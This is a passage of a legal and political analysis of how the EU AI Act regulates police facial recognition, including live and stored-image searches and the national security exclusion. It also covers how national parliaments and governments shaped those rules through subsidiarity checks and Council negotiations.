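The Act also leaves much of the remedy to the states. Each state decides how far fines may apply to its own public authorities, so one data protection authority may be able to fine a police force for an illegal search while the authority in a neighbouring state cannot. What police must tell the people they have searched for depends on how each of the 27 states has written the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) into its own law.

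### Searches of stored images

Post RBI is legal by default, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Under Article 26(10), police searching recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person need permission from a judge or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. The administrative authority does not have to be independent, but a court must be able to review its decision. Police need no permission to initially identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence.

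Article 26(10) requires each use to be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, but it does not list which offences qualify or set a minimum sentence they must carry. Police may not run untargeted searches of stored images with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person. As with live searches, they may not take an adverse legal decision based solely on the result. They must record each use in the police file and show the record to the supervisory authorities on request. They must also report to those authorities once a year, but the Commission does not have to publish EU-wide figures.

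In recital 32, legislators justified the stricter treatment of live RBI partly because its effects are immediate and officers have little chance to check or correct a result. This is a good reason to worry more about errors in live searches, but it does not show that stored searches intrude on fewer people. A police force that runs a month of station video through its software scans far more faces than it would in one morning of live scanning.

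### A robbery suspect at the station

Suppose a man robs a jeweller at knifepoint. The shop's camera records his face, and a witness says he takes a train from the nearby station most mornings. The police want to scan passengers' faces live at the station the next day. If that fails, they want to search video the station's cameras have already recorded.

For the live scan, the police first need a national law that allows searches for suspects and covers this offence. Annex II includes robbery only if it is organised or armed, so this one qualifies because the man had a knife. If he had pushed the jeweller over and grabbed a watch, the exception for suspects would not apply anywhere in the EU unless he belonged to an organised group. National law decides whether a toy gun makes a robbery armed. It also sets the maximum sentence for armed robbery, which is likely to be well above the required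 four years in most states.

The police have a night to obtain a permit, so they would struggle to justify starting without one unless nobody with the power to issue it was on duty. The permit should cover the station and the morning trains, with one face on the watchlist, but the Act does not set a limit on the number of mornings.

On Wednesday the system flags a man on platform 3. Officers may stop him and compare him with the picture, but they cannot arrest him on the match alone. If they had started using the system without a permit and a judge later refused one, they would have to delete the match. National rules on evidence would decide whether a court could still consider a stolen watch they found in his bag.

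The recorded material allows two searches. The police can compare the face from the jeweller's camera with their own database of photographs to find a name. This is an initial identification, so Article 26(10) requires no permission. Once they have a name, they may want to trace the man through a week of station video, which requires the software to analyse other passengers' faces too. This is a targeted search for a suspect, so they need permission. A force that has no name yet could argue that searching the week of video is also part of the initial identification, and the wording gives a judge little help in deciding whether it is. The same rules would apply to a lesser offence, such as stealing a bicycle.

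| Question | Live scan | Search of recorded video | What national law decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a national law allow it first? | Yes | Not under the AI Act, but the LED normally requires a legal basis | Whether to allow it, and for which purposes |
| Does the robbery qualify? | Only if it was armed or organised and can bring four years in prison | Yes, like any other offence | Definitions, sentences and any narrower list |
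| Who gives permission? | A judge or an independent authority | A judge or an authority whose decisions a court can review, except for initial identification | Which body |
| How late can the police ask? | 24 hours, and only in urgent cases | 48 hours | Any shorter deadline |
| What do the supervisors learn? | Each use, by notification | A yearly report, and the file if they ask | Any wider duty to report |

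### National security, Ireland and Denmark

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by private contractors. Recital 24 covers changes of purpose. For example, if an intelligence service lends its facial recognition system to the police for a robbery inquiry, the Act applies to that use, even if the loan is temporary. If the service borrows a police system to protect national security, the Act does not apply to that use.

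Article 5 lists preventing terrorist attacks among its exceptions, which suggests that legislators saw it as police work, but security services do it too. A government that wants more surveillance could therefore assign face searches to its security service. The Court of Justice's 2020 judgment on British intelligence agencies limits this only if somebody brings a case, and few people learn that a security service has searched for their face. The Act's national security exclusion does not stop a parliament from limiting its own security service.

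The positions of Ireland and Denmark follow from the Act's two legal bases, Articles 16 and 114 TFEU. Article 16 is the basis for the rules on police use of remote biometric identification and biometric categorisation, and on predicting whether individuals will offend. The Irish and Danish protocols on justice and policing affect only these rules.

Denmark's exemption covers Article 26(10) as well as the ban on live RBI and its permit rules. Ireland's depends on which EU rules on police or judicial cooperation it has joined, so it may cover some kinds of police work and not others. Both countries have written the LED into national law, and those laws still restrict their police. The AI Act's product requirements and its ban on scraped databases also apply in both countries. The Act thus prohibits live facial recognition by default in Sweden but not in Denmark, where parliament would have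 to pass a ban if it wanted one.

### Which dates now apply

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. It added bans to Article 5 on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but left the rules on live RBI unchanged.

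| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| Ban on live RBI by police, with its exceptions and conditions | 2 February 2025 |
| Requirements for high-risk biometric and police systems, including Article 26(10) on stored images | 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |
| The same requirements for public authorities' systems already on the market by 2 December 2027, unless their design changes significantly | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

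The grace period in the last row also covers later units of a model if the supplier lawfully sold one unit before December 2027. A police force could therefore buy such a system in 2029 and not have to follow Article 26(10) until August 2030. Until then, the LED and national law govern its searches of stored images.

Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to states that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities. Suppliers can reasonably say that they need standards before they can show that their software is accurate enough. The argument is weaker for the permission police need under Article 26(10), because a judge doesn't need a technical standard to decide whether to allow a search.

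The delay also means that police in states such as Sweden can use live facial recognition before the Act's requirements for the software apply. Suppliers do not yet have to meet its rules on accuracy and automatic logs, and the requirement for two people to confirm a match is not yet in force. A police force can write these conditions into its contracts. Article 5 already requires police to carry out a fundamental rights assessment for live searches, although the general rules on such assessments in Article 27 start only in December 2027. The Omnibus requires the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to produce a template for these assessments, and allows police to refer to parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

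### Whether a state may be stricter

Parliaments that want less surveillance face a different legal problem, pre-emption, in which full harmonisation displaces stricter national rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission's first draft could pre-empt national limits on the use of AI.

The draft AI Act's duties fell mainly on high-risk systems, but it claimed to harmonise the rules for all AI, which it defined broadly enough to include features of most software. EU product laws do not normally harmonise subjects on which they impose no requirements. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the draft might therefore have stopped states from regulating systems that the EU had left unregulated. They called this a "cliff edge" between detailed rules for some systems and practically none for the rest.

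They distinguished selling AI from using it. A state that wanted extra conditions for selling AI, such as a limit on its carbon footprint, would need the Commission's approval under the exceptions in Article 114. National limits on use were harder to judge, because earlier EU laws of this type had not put duties on users. If the Act harmonised use completely, France might have to set aside its existing transparency rules for public bodies' algorithms.

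The Court of Justice avoided this problem for tobacco packaging in *Philip Morris* (2016). It held that states could regulate the aspects of packaging that the directive did not harmonise, because its wording covered only "certain aspects" and a clause let states go further. The draft AI Act had no equivalent that covered the use of AI in general. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius added that even if a court read the Act as partial harmonisation, companies could still challenge national limits on use as barriers to trade, and states would have to show that the limits were proportionate.

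Legislators addressed part of this criticism in the final text. Article 5(5) allows states to pass more restrictive laws on RBI, and Article 26(10) contains a similar clause for stored images. Recital 9 protects national laws that limit the use of AI for other legitimate reasons, such as labour law and the protection of minors, if those laws are not specific to AI. Article 2(11) lets states give workers better protection against their employers' use of AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a state forbidding employers to use emotion recognition for medical purposes, which Article 5 would otherwise allow. These guidelines are not binding, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes on its page *Prohibited practices*. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

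The final text largely settles the dispute over police facial recognition in favour of stricter states. The Act does not expressly allow stricter laws on software that forecasts burglary locations without profiling anybody, and such software appears to fall outside both the bans and the high-risk list. A state can still decline to buy it or forbid its police to use it, and it is hard to see how trade law could oblige a police force to use a product. A ban on selling the software to anyone in the country would be much easier to challenge.

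### Facial recognition by private companies

The position of private companies is less clear. A shop, stadium or railway company that runs live facial recognition for its own security does not breach Article 5(1)(h), even if it is looking for thieves. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission accepts this in its guidelines and points instead to the high-risk rules, which will not apply until December 2027. In the meantime, the main restriction is the GDPR, which national data protection authorities have already relied on to prohibit some private uses. The Dutch authority, for example, has rejected the argument that a company may process biometric data because other people have an interest in fighting crime.

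National parliaments that want to ban such uses outright, rather than leave them to case-by-case decisions, can point to the last sentence of Article 5(5), which allows stricter laws on RBI without mentioning police or live searches. Companies could reply that the rest of the paragraph concerns only live searches by police, and that under recital 1 states may not restrict the use of AI unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. Article 9(4) of the GDPR is a firmer basis, because it allows states to add their own limits on processing biometric data, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact. A national law that limited the processing of face data would therefore be legally safer than one that banned a type of AI product.

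The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, in Article 5, covers only workplaces and education. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a supermarket or bank whose cameras look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery. Article 5 does not prohibit this if the company does not track its employees and has sufficient safeguards. The Act lets states protect workers more strictly but has no similar clause for customers, so national parliaments have less legal basis for restricting software that reads customers' emotions.

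The Act also does not specify at what point the police become responsible for a search that a company carries out. If the police in the robbery case gave the station's operator the suspect's picture and asked it to scan passengers, the operator would be acting for the police, who would need a national law and a permit. If the operator kept its own list of known pickpockets and called the police after a match, it would probably be acting for itself. Many arrangements could fall between these two, such as a list to which both the operator and the police add names.

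## What national parliaments said in subsidiarity checks

National parliaments had an obvious opportunity to object to the proposed AI Act on the ground that police surveillance should remain a national matter. Seven chambers commented on the proposal between 2021 and 2023, some of them on facial recognition, but none sent a reasoned opinion. Two of the seven, the French Senate and the German Bundesrat, where the Länder governments sit, formally opposed the EU's data protection regulation in 2012 and its media law in 2022.

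### Eight weeks and 54 votes

The Lisbon Treaty created the procedure for subsidiarity checks, known as the early warning system, in 2009. Parliaments have eight weeks to respond, starting once the text exists in every official language. The Commission does not count August or the days from 20 December to 10 January. A submission qualifies as a reasoned opinion only if it clearly states a breach of subsidiarity and the chamber sends it within the eight weeks, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2012 on Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2013).

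Each of the 27 national parliaments has two votes. Sweden's single-chamber Riksdag casts both, while Germany's Bundestag and Bundesrat cast one each. The consequences of a subsidiarity complaint depend on how many of the 54 votes support it.

| Result | Votes needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No card | Fewer than 18 | The EU institutions must take account of the reasoned opinions, and the Commission replies to them |
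| Yellow card | 18, or 14 for police cooperation and criminal justice | The Commission must review the draft. It may keep, amend or withdraw it, and must give reasons |
| Orange card | 28, under the ordinary legislative procedure | The Commission must review the draft and justify keeping it. A majority in the European Parliament, or 55% of the governments in the Council, can then drop it |

Even an orange card blocks a proposal only if the Parliament or the Council then rejects it. The lower threshold of 14 votes applies only to proposals under the treaty chapters on police cooperation and criminal justice. The LED and the AI Act both bind police forces, but neither is based on those chapters, so opponents would have needed 18 votes.

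By November 2025 national parliaments had sent 577 submissions that EU legislators count as subsidiarity checks or reasoned opinions, and 3,803 other contributions, according to the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025). The parliaments had triggered three yellow cards and no orange card. By October 2019 they had sent 479 reasoned opinions. If the two counts are comparable, they sent about 48 a year in the first decade of the checks and about 16 a year after that.

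The three yellow cards had mixed results:

- In 2012 twelve chambers with 19 votes objected to a regulation on the right to strike in cross-border disputes. The Commission found no breach of subsidiarity but withdrew the proposal, explaining that it was unlikely to win enough support in the Parliament and the Council.
- In 2013 chambers objected to the creation of a European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Commission kept its proposal. The governments could not agree unanimously, and 20 of them went ahead without the others in 2017.
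- In 2016 chambers from 11 states objected to new rules on workers whom companies post abroad. The Commission kept this proposal too, and it became law in 2018.

A yellow card has probably never stopped a law by itself. The European Parliament found little evidence that reasoned opinions lead the Commission to change its proposals significantly. The system has led to only two cases before the Court of Justice, which found no breach of subsidiarity in either.

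### What chambers argue when they object

Between November 2014 and October 2019, chambers of national parliaments sent 185 reasoned opinions on 78 draft laws. A legal review sorted the arguments in all 185 into five groups: subsidiarity in the strict sense, the EU's lack of power to act, proportionality, other legal defects in the draft, and poor justification by the Commission. Most opinions used several kinds of argument, so the figures below add up to more than 185. The table splits other legal defects into the two main complaints.

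| Argument | Reasoned opinions |
|---|---|
| States can achieve the aim well enough, or the EU would not do it better | 151 |
| The Commission did not justify its proposal properly | 79 |
| The draft goes further than its aim requires | 63 |
| The draft rests on the wrong treaty article | 35 |
| The EU has no power to act | 30 |
| The draft lets the Commission add too many rules later | 17 |

In 34 opinions, the chamber made no direct argument about subsidiarity, although that is the only question the procedure covers. Some chambers sent a reasoned opinion without finding a clear breach. Chambers that did discuss subsidiarity mostly argued that their own country could achieve the aim, and much less often compared national action with what the EU could do. The comparison matters in fields with spillovers between countries, because a parliament may show convincingly that its own state protects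 police data well, but its citizens' data may also be in a neighbouring state's files.

The review has no category for objections to a law's effect on fundamental rights, though a few chambers alleged breaches of other treaty articles, such as the one on equal pay.

Chambers rarely object. About four out of five draft laws in those years drew no reasoned opinion, and 44 of the other 78 drew just one. The Riksdag sent 32 opinions, more than any other chamber, while six chambers sent none. Most opinions concerned the internal market, followed by energy and transport.

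The main technology and data proposals did not come close to a yellow card either. The votes in this table are based on the number of chambers in each parliament.

| Proposal | Chambers that sent a reasoned opinion | Votes, with 18 needed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (2012) | Bundesrat, Belgian Chamber of Representatives, French Senate, Riksdag | 5 |
| LED (2012) | Bundesrat, Riksdag | 3 |
| AI Act (2021) | None | 0 |
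| European Media Freedom Act (2022) | Bundesrat, French Senate, Danish parliament, Hungarian National Assembly | 6 |

### Data protection in 2012

In January 2012 the European Commission proposed the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) together. In its annual report, the Commission described the GDPR as one of eight proposals that each received three reasoned opinions, but it listed four for the GDPR in the annex.

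Some chambers wanted to confine the regulation to data that crosses borders. They also argued that it went too far because it could affect how public bodies handle personal data, particularly in health and social services. Several complained that the Commission would be able to add too many rules later without going back to the legislators. Many governments in the Council, and some members of the European Parliament, shared this last concern.

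The Commission replied that a regulation would guarantee a high level of protection throughout the EU and let data move freely within it. It added that states would keep some discretion over their public sectors, and that it needed its extra powers to keep the law up to date as technology changed.

These chambers were resisting a common rule, but their objections do not show whether they wanted more surveillance or less. The regulation would replace strict national laws as well as lax ones. A chamber in a country with strong data protection might have complained about domestic data because it feared losing some of that protection, while another might have made the same complaint because it wanted its authorities to handle data more freely.

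The EU's 2008 rules on police data covered only data that forces exchanged with other states, and the Commission proposed to extend them to data that a force collects and uses at home. If legislators had kept the old limit, the LED would not apply when a French or German force searches its own database of photographs for a face. National law would then be the main restriction on such searches until the AI Act's rules on stored images start to apply.

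### Seven comments on the AI Act

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. *COM(2021)0206*, an entry in the European Parliament's register of submissions from national parliaments, lists seven contributions and no reasoned opinions. Five reached the Parliament between June and October 2021, from the Czech Chamber of Deputies, the Portuguese parliament, the Czech Senate, the Bundesrat and the Polish Senate. The Italian Chamber of Deputies followed in April 2022 and the French Senate in April 2023, both long after the eight-week limit. The governments had agreed their common position in the Council four months before the French comments arrived.

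Official headings are an unreliable guide to what a chamber has sent, and counting them overstates national resistance in some files. The Council's staff used the title *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* for submissions from the Portuguese Parliament (2021) and the Italian Chamber of Deputies (2022), but the European Parliament lists both as ordinary contributions. They had given the same title to the Italian Chamber's 2012 submission on the GDPR, which the Commission did not count as a reasoned opinion. They also headed the Czech Chamber of Deputies' comments on the media law *Reasoned opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2022), but the Commission treated those comments as political dialogue.

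### The Bundesrat's opinion and the Commission's reply

Bundesrat (2021) is the longest of the AI Act comments discussed here, with 84 numbered points over 29 pages. The Bundesrat welcomed a uniform European framework for AI and supported strict duties for high-risk systems. It wanted a narrower definition of AI, since the draft could have covered software that merely calculates an average, and it warned the Commission not to burden small companies.

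The Bundesrat asked the federal government to negotiate restrictions on companies' use of biometric identification and emotion recognition. It argued in point 21 that unlimited use could allow companies to build detailed profiles of customers and manipulate their choices. It also said that emotion recognition could misjudge people, with serious consequences, and that a duty to inform them would not prevent this. The Bundesrat also wanted the ban on social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour, to cover companies whose services people need to take part in society.

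Point 55 concerns live facial recognition by police. The members observed that the draft allowed it under certain conditions rather than actually banning it. Because of the dangers, they suggested a separate risk class for these systems and said any permitted use should meet the requirements for high-risk AI.

The members took nearly the opposite position five pages later. In points 66 and 67 they asked the EU to exclude police and prosecutors entirely from the regulation, because legislators had designed it for business and society. They said that national criminal procedure and police laws should govern how these authorities use AI, and that the EU's power to legislate in this area was "äußerst begrenzt" (extremely limited). They demanded that the EU stay within its powers and not tighten the rules for security authorities disproportionately. They also asked for an impact assessment specifically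 on internal security.

If the EU insisted on covering police, they wrote in point 68, it should do so in a separate set of rules that kept the authorities effective and able to react quickly. Point 69 lists practical complaints:

- The high-risk category would bring extra testing, supervision and documentation for systems that identify people at a distance, detect faked recordings or assess the reliability of evidence.
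- The conditions for using facial recognition on video surveillance to find offenders, or people whom police consider dangerous, were too strict.
- The definition of AI might cover software that police already used, such as tools that find and sort images of child abuse.
- The restrictions could delay urgent investigations.

The opinion thus asks for both stricter and looser rules. The Bundesrat wanted less surveillance by companies and, in point 55, firmer limits on live facial recognition by police, but in points 66 to 69 it wanted the police to have more freedom. This is partly because several specialist committees make recommendations on an EU proposal and the Länder governments vote on them point by point, so an argument from consumer protection officials can end up beside one from interior ministers.

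Its argument about powers is also weaker for facial recognition. Article 16 TFEU covers police use of face templates, so "extremely limited" is an exaggeration there. The argument is stronger against testing requirements for software that a police force writes for its own use and never sells, because those requirements rest mainly on the EU's power over the internal market.

None of this amounted to a reasoned opinion. The members adopted the text under the German law on cooperation between the federal government and the Länder in EU affairs, under which they advise the government on its negotiating position. They mentioned subsidiarity only in point 83, a single sentence that also mentions the division of powers, and did not say that the proposal breached subsidiarity. The Bundesrat has argued in other files that a subsidiarity check must include a check of the EU's powers, so its members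 could have raised points 66 and 67 as a formal objection.

The European Commission replied to the Bundesrat on 20 December 2021 in its *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zu dem Beschluss des Bundesrates* (2021). It pointed out that the proposal excluded national security. It called the duties on law enforcement authorities proportionate, limited to the absolute minimum and already covered by an impact assessment. Its main argument was that only a horizontal approach, meaning one set of rules for all sectors, could prevent divergences that businesses would find hard to manage. Private and public bodies can use the same software, and the Commission said it would struggle to justify different definitions of AI or different safety requirements in each sector. It added that a horizontal approach could still allow for the special features of policing.

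The argument about suppliers' costs comes from the economics of federalism and has little to do with protecting people from police surveillance. Differences in how police use the technology were also part of the plan, since the 2021 draft already let each state decide whether to allow live facial recognition. The Commission said it had noted the request to restrict biometric identification by companies, but it did not answer the objection that its ban on police use was really a conditional permission.

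### Two warnings from Prague

Both Czech chambers supported the AI Act and their government's position on it, but warned about surveillance. In the Chamber of Deputies' *Resolution No. 471* (2021), adopted on 8 June, the European affairs committee pointed out that state institutions could misuse surveillance technologies. It also complained that the Commission had not dealt with "mass corporate surveillance", in which companies store so much data that they could create their own credit scores. The committee wanted independent bodies, rather than manufacturers, to assess technologies with a large effect on people's lives. It sent the resolution expressly as part of the political dialogue, so it did not claim a breach of subsidiarity.

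In its *Resolution of the Senate* (2021), adopted on 21 July, the Czech Senate listed real-time remote biometric identification, social scoring, the prediction of behaviour and automated censorship among the practices that could restrict human rights and damage the foundations of democracy. It said the danger existed whether states, companies or individuals carried out these practices, and "regardless of justification".

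In its passage on policing, the Bundesrat thought that searching for offenders justified looser conditions, whereas the Czech Senate thought that a good purpose did not remove the danger. The Czech Senate did not ask for a complete ban, however. It called for clear rights and duties, thorough public scrutiny of AI systems, and new rules that would not interfere in the powers of the member states.

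The warning therefore suggests a preference for less surveillance, but the remark about national powers is ambiguous. A parliament that distrusts facial recognition may want a strict EU rule that binds its own police, or it may want to keep the power to set stricter rules than the EU's. The senators did not say which they preferred.

### Media powers and spyware in 2022

The European Media Freedom Act drew the most formal opposition of the four proposals. The Commission published it in September 2022 to protect editorial independence and public broadcasters and to coordinate national media regulators. Article 4 of the draft would also have barred states from installing spyware (software that secretly reads a phone or computer) on journalists' devices, with exceptions for national security and investigations of serious crime.

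The four chambers that sent reasoned opinions objected mainly to EU control over the media:

- The Bundesrat argued that the draft interfered too much with the cultural powers of the member states and with existing German regulation, which is a matter for the Länder. It also rejected the internal market as a legal basis.
- The French Senate argued that economic criteria could not secure diversity of opinion. It questioned the legal basis and what the EU would add to national rules.
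- The Danish parliament considered that most news media serve a national audience, so harmonisation was unnecessary. In Folketinget's *Reasoned opinion concerning the Commission proposal concerning a media freedom act* (2022), a majority of eleven parties objected specifically to Article 5, on public service media, and Article 6, on editorial independence.
- The Hungarian National Assembly (2022) objected to the legal basis, the EU's lack of power over parts of the media field and the choice of a regulation. It also saw too much harmonisation for countries with different traditions.

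The Danish parties did not object to the spyware rule, and the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)640* (2023), which summarises parliaments' 2022 submissions, reports no objection to it from any of the four. It would be wrong to count these opinions as demands for more freedom to surveil.

However, an objection to the legal basis affects the whole law. If the Commission had accepted that the internal market was not a valid basis for the proposal, the limit on spyware would have been lost too, whatever the chambers thought of it. A government that wanted to keep its access to journalists' phones could therefore have gained from a complaint about cultural traditions. The opinions do not show that any chamber had this motive.

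The Commission answered that the problems in the media market crossed borders and that Article 114 TFEU allowed it to consider fundamental rights when regulating that market. It had chosen a regulation partly to give media companies rights they could use directly in states where the market was not working properly. This is close to Madison's argument that a larger political unit can protect people from their own government. In its reply to the Bundesrat on the AI Act, the Commission had defended a common rule for police mainly by pointing to the needs of business.

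### The digital proposals of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed two packages of changes to existing technology laws. Legislators later used the first, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The second, usually called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and cybersecurity laws, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*.

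The Commission published the second proposal on 19 November 2025, but the eight weeks began on 19 January 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's online file on the proposal, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2025), and so ended in mid-March. The Czech and Italian Senates had sent opinions by then, as had the Dutch Senate, whose *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2026) also covered the changes to the AI Act, according to its cover note. The Romanian Senate's *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2026) reached the Council on 30 March, about two weeks too late to count as a reasoned opinion. All these opinions carry the Council's standard heading, which does not indicate whether a chamber alleged a breach.

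Subsidiarity would have been an awkward ground for a national parliament to object to the delay to the AI Act. The Act is an EU regulation, so only the EU can change its dates, and a parliament could not argue that member states would handle the postponement better themselves. A chamber that thinks the EU is loosening the GDPR too much has the same difficulty, because its complaint is that the new text would protect people less, and the procedure does not cover that.

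### How much silence proves

Most draft laws draw no reasoned opinion, so the lack of one on the AI Act is weak evidence that parliaments approved of it. The European Commission reported that in 2022 the ten most active of the 39 chambers sent 279 of the 355 opinions (79%), while seven chambers sent no opinion of any kind. Silence on facial recognition is no evidence of a chamber's views if it never comments on draft laws, but it means more if the chamber comments often.

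The Riksdag is the most informative case because it checks every proposal for subsidiarity, dividing the work among its specialist committees. It sent 20 of the 70 reasoned opinions that the Commission received in 2012, and objected to both data protection proposals that year. It sent no reasoned opinion on the AI Act, most likely because its committees found no breach of subsidiarity. This does not show that Swedish politicians liked the rules on facial recognition or wanted their police to use it.

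The Bundesrat and the French Senate also knew how to object formally, so inexperience does not explain why neither did. The Bundesrat welcomed a uniform framework for AI as a whole, which suggests why it held back. It disliked the framework's application to police, but a reasoned opinion would have set it against a law it mostly supported, and would have supplied only one of the 18 votes needed for a review.

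Lack of time is another explanation. The AI Act proposal ran to more than 100 pages and covered uses from medical devices to courts. A small committee secretariat would have struggled to work out its effect on police in eight weeks, particularly when the final rules depended on later negotiations. The European Parliament also blamed the rare use of yellow cards on a lack of transparency in EU law-making and a lack of knowledge about it. It added that when one parliament holds back, the others find it harder to reach the threshold.

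The draft gave parliaments little reason to object. Parliaments that opposed live facial recognition could keep it illegal at home, and a subsidiarity complaint would have challenged a law that restricted it elsewhere. Those that wanted it could use the exceptions. Chambers that found the exceptions too narrow had the strongest reason to complain, as the Bundesrat did, but many of the changes they wanted concerned the details of the conditions rather than whether the EU should act.

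Message scanning shows most clearly that parliaments may oppose a proposal even when they submit few reasoned opinions. The Commission proposed compulsory scanning in May 2022. Only four EU proposals drew more than one reasoned opinion that year, and this was not one of them, yet some parliaments strongly opposed it. The Austrian parliament, for instance, gave its minister in the Council a binding mandate.

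COSAC, the national parliaments' joint conference on EU affairs, has proposed making the procedure easier to use by extending the deadline to ten weeks and lowering the yellow card threshold from a third of the votes to a quarter. The European Parliament favours twelve weeks, which would require a treaty change. More time would help chambers with few staff. But a quarter of the votes is 14, and even the media law attracted only six. Chambers would also still have no formal way to object that a proposal permits too much surveillance.

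## How parliaments and governments changed EU surveillance proposals

National parliaments can also shape an EU law through their own ministers, who negotiate and vote in the Council. A minister may object at any time until the final vote and on any ground, including that a proposal permits too much surveillance. Between 2021 and 2026, governments used this influence to push for both more and less surveillance. The Council wanted to give police more freedom to use live facial recognition than the Commission had proposed. A minority of governments blocked a duty to scan private messages that the Commission wanted to impose on companies in every state.

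Once the Council and the European Parliament have each agreed on a version of a proposal, small teams from both merge the two versions in trilogues, which are closed meetings with the Commission.

### Four versions of the rule on facial recognition

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live RBI in public places | Ban for police, with exceptions | Ban for police, with exceptions | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban for police, with exceptions |
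| Exception for victims | Possible victims of crime, including missing children | Possible victims of crime | None | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people |
| Exception for threats | Imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | Threat to life, health, safety or critical infrastructure, imminent or not, or a terrorist attack | None | Imminent threat to life or safety, or a present or foreseeable terrorist threat |
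| Exception for suspects | 32 offences, if they can bring three years in prison | The same, plus any other offence that can bring five years | None | 16 offences, if they can bring four years |
| Permission for live RBI | Judge or independent authority. In urgent cases police may ask during or after the search | The same, but police must ask during the search and stop if refused | Not needed, since there are no exceptions | Judge or independent authority. In urgent cases police must ask within 24 hours |
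| Post RBI | High-risk, no permission | High-risk, no permission | Ban, unless a judge approves a search linked to a serious crime already committed | High-risk, with permission within 48 hours for targeted searches |
| National security | Only purely military systems are outside the law | Outside the law | Only purely military systems are outside the law | Outside the law |

The Commission's draft already let each member state decide whether to allow live facial recognition, so no government had to negotiate for the right to keep it illegal. Governments argued mainly about how much a state that wanted the technology could do with it.

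### What governments asked for

In November 2021 European Union officials compiled written comments from 17 governments on the Commission's draft. The public version has gaps, because the Council blacked out several entries, including some beside the ban on live RBI. Four of the governments whose comments are legible wanted more freedom for their police:

- Czechia wanted police to be able to look for witnesses and for convicts on the run. It also proposed a fourth purpose, preventing crime in sensitive places such as airports, and would have required outside permission only for that one. It complained that the list of offences left out damage to a dam or to the electricity network.
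- Sweden wanted to use live searches to prevent and disrupt the listed crimes, as well as to find suspects. Near customs posts, it wanted police to be able to search for smugglers facing as little as two years in prison, with an internal order instead of outside permission.
- Estonia wanted to search for missing children before there was any sign of a crime, and for people with mental problems. Like the Bundesrat, it preferred a separate law for police.
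- Malta argued that asking permission for each use would defeat the purpose of deploying AI quickly to save lives.

Three governments, by contrast, leaned towards stricter rules. Slovakia suggested a temporary but complete ban on live remote biometric identification by police. Belgium, citing the EU's data protection authorities, favoured a general ban on live recognition of people's features in public places, but also asked for a study of workable exceptions. Austria questioned why the draft treated searches of stored images as less harmful than live ones, since both analyse faces captured by cameras.

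The draft's ban covered police but not companies. Sweden thought police should have at least as much freedom as private users, while Austria and Slovakia thought the ban should cover private users too.

Spain fits neither group. It wanted a further exception for managing large events such as sports competitions and summits, but also insisted that only a judge should give permission. It thought that fraud, computer crime and helping people enter a country illegally were not serious enough to justify live searches, and none of the three is on the final list of offences.

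Even governments that wanted strict rules for police wanted their security services exempt. Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden asked for a national security exclusion. Sweden argued that the treaty's wording on national security might not be enough because, after the Court of Justice's 2020 judgments on communications data, a law had to state explicitly which security activities it excluded.

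Some of these requests reappear in the Council's text. The clause on national security closely follows Sweden's draft, and the rule on urgent searches is almost word for word Malta's. The Council dropped the word "imminent", as Czechia had asked, and added threats to critical infrastructure, which would cover the Czech examples of the dam and the power network. Czechia also held the rotating Council presidency, and so chaired the negotiations, when governments agreed the text in December 2022. Two months earlier, a Czech paper had already treated the exclusion of national security as settled, according to a Euractiv report relayed in Biometric Update's *EU Parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center*. Similar wording does not prove that a comment caused a change, because several governments may have wanted the same thing and some of their comments are secret.

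The Council did not accept proposals to make airports, customs areas and sports events grounds for live searches. Sweden's 2026 police law therefore requires an offence that can bring four years in prison, rather than the two years its government once wanted near customs posts.

Germany's governing parties promised in their 2021 coalition agreement to seek an EU-wide ban on biometric recognition in public places, but the Council kept the exceptions in the proposed AI Act. The Bundesrat had asked for nearly the opposite of the coalition's position on behalf of the police, so Germany had no single view of the Act.

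### Parliament's total ban and the final bargain

The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, had tried and failed to restore exceptions to the ban on live biometric searches in public spaces. The ban would have removed each government's option to allow such searches.

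The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks. Parliament gave up the total ban, but the final exceptions are narrower in some respects than the Council's. The list of offences is half as long, the minimum sentence is higher than the three years in both the Commission's and the Council's texts, and threats other than terrorism must again be "imminent". The ban on scraping faces from the web also came from Parliament's version.

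According to *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, Parliament failed in its declared aim, and the exceptions could lead to a dangerous expansion of live remote biometric identification. This criticism is fair if the Act is compared with Parliament's own text, but the Act is still more restrictive than having no EU law, because police now need a national statute before they can use live identification on a street.

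### The dispute over recorded images

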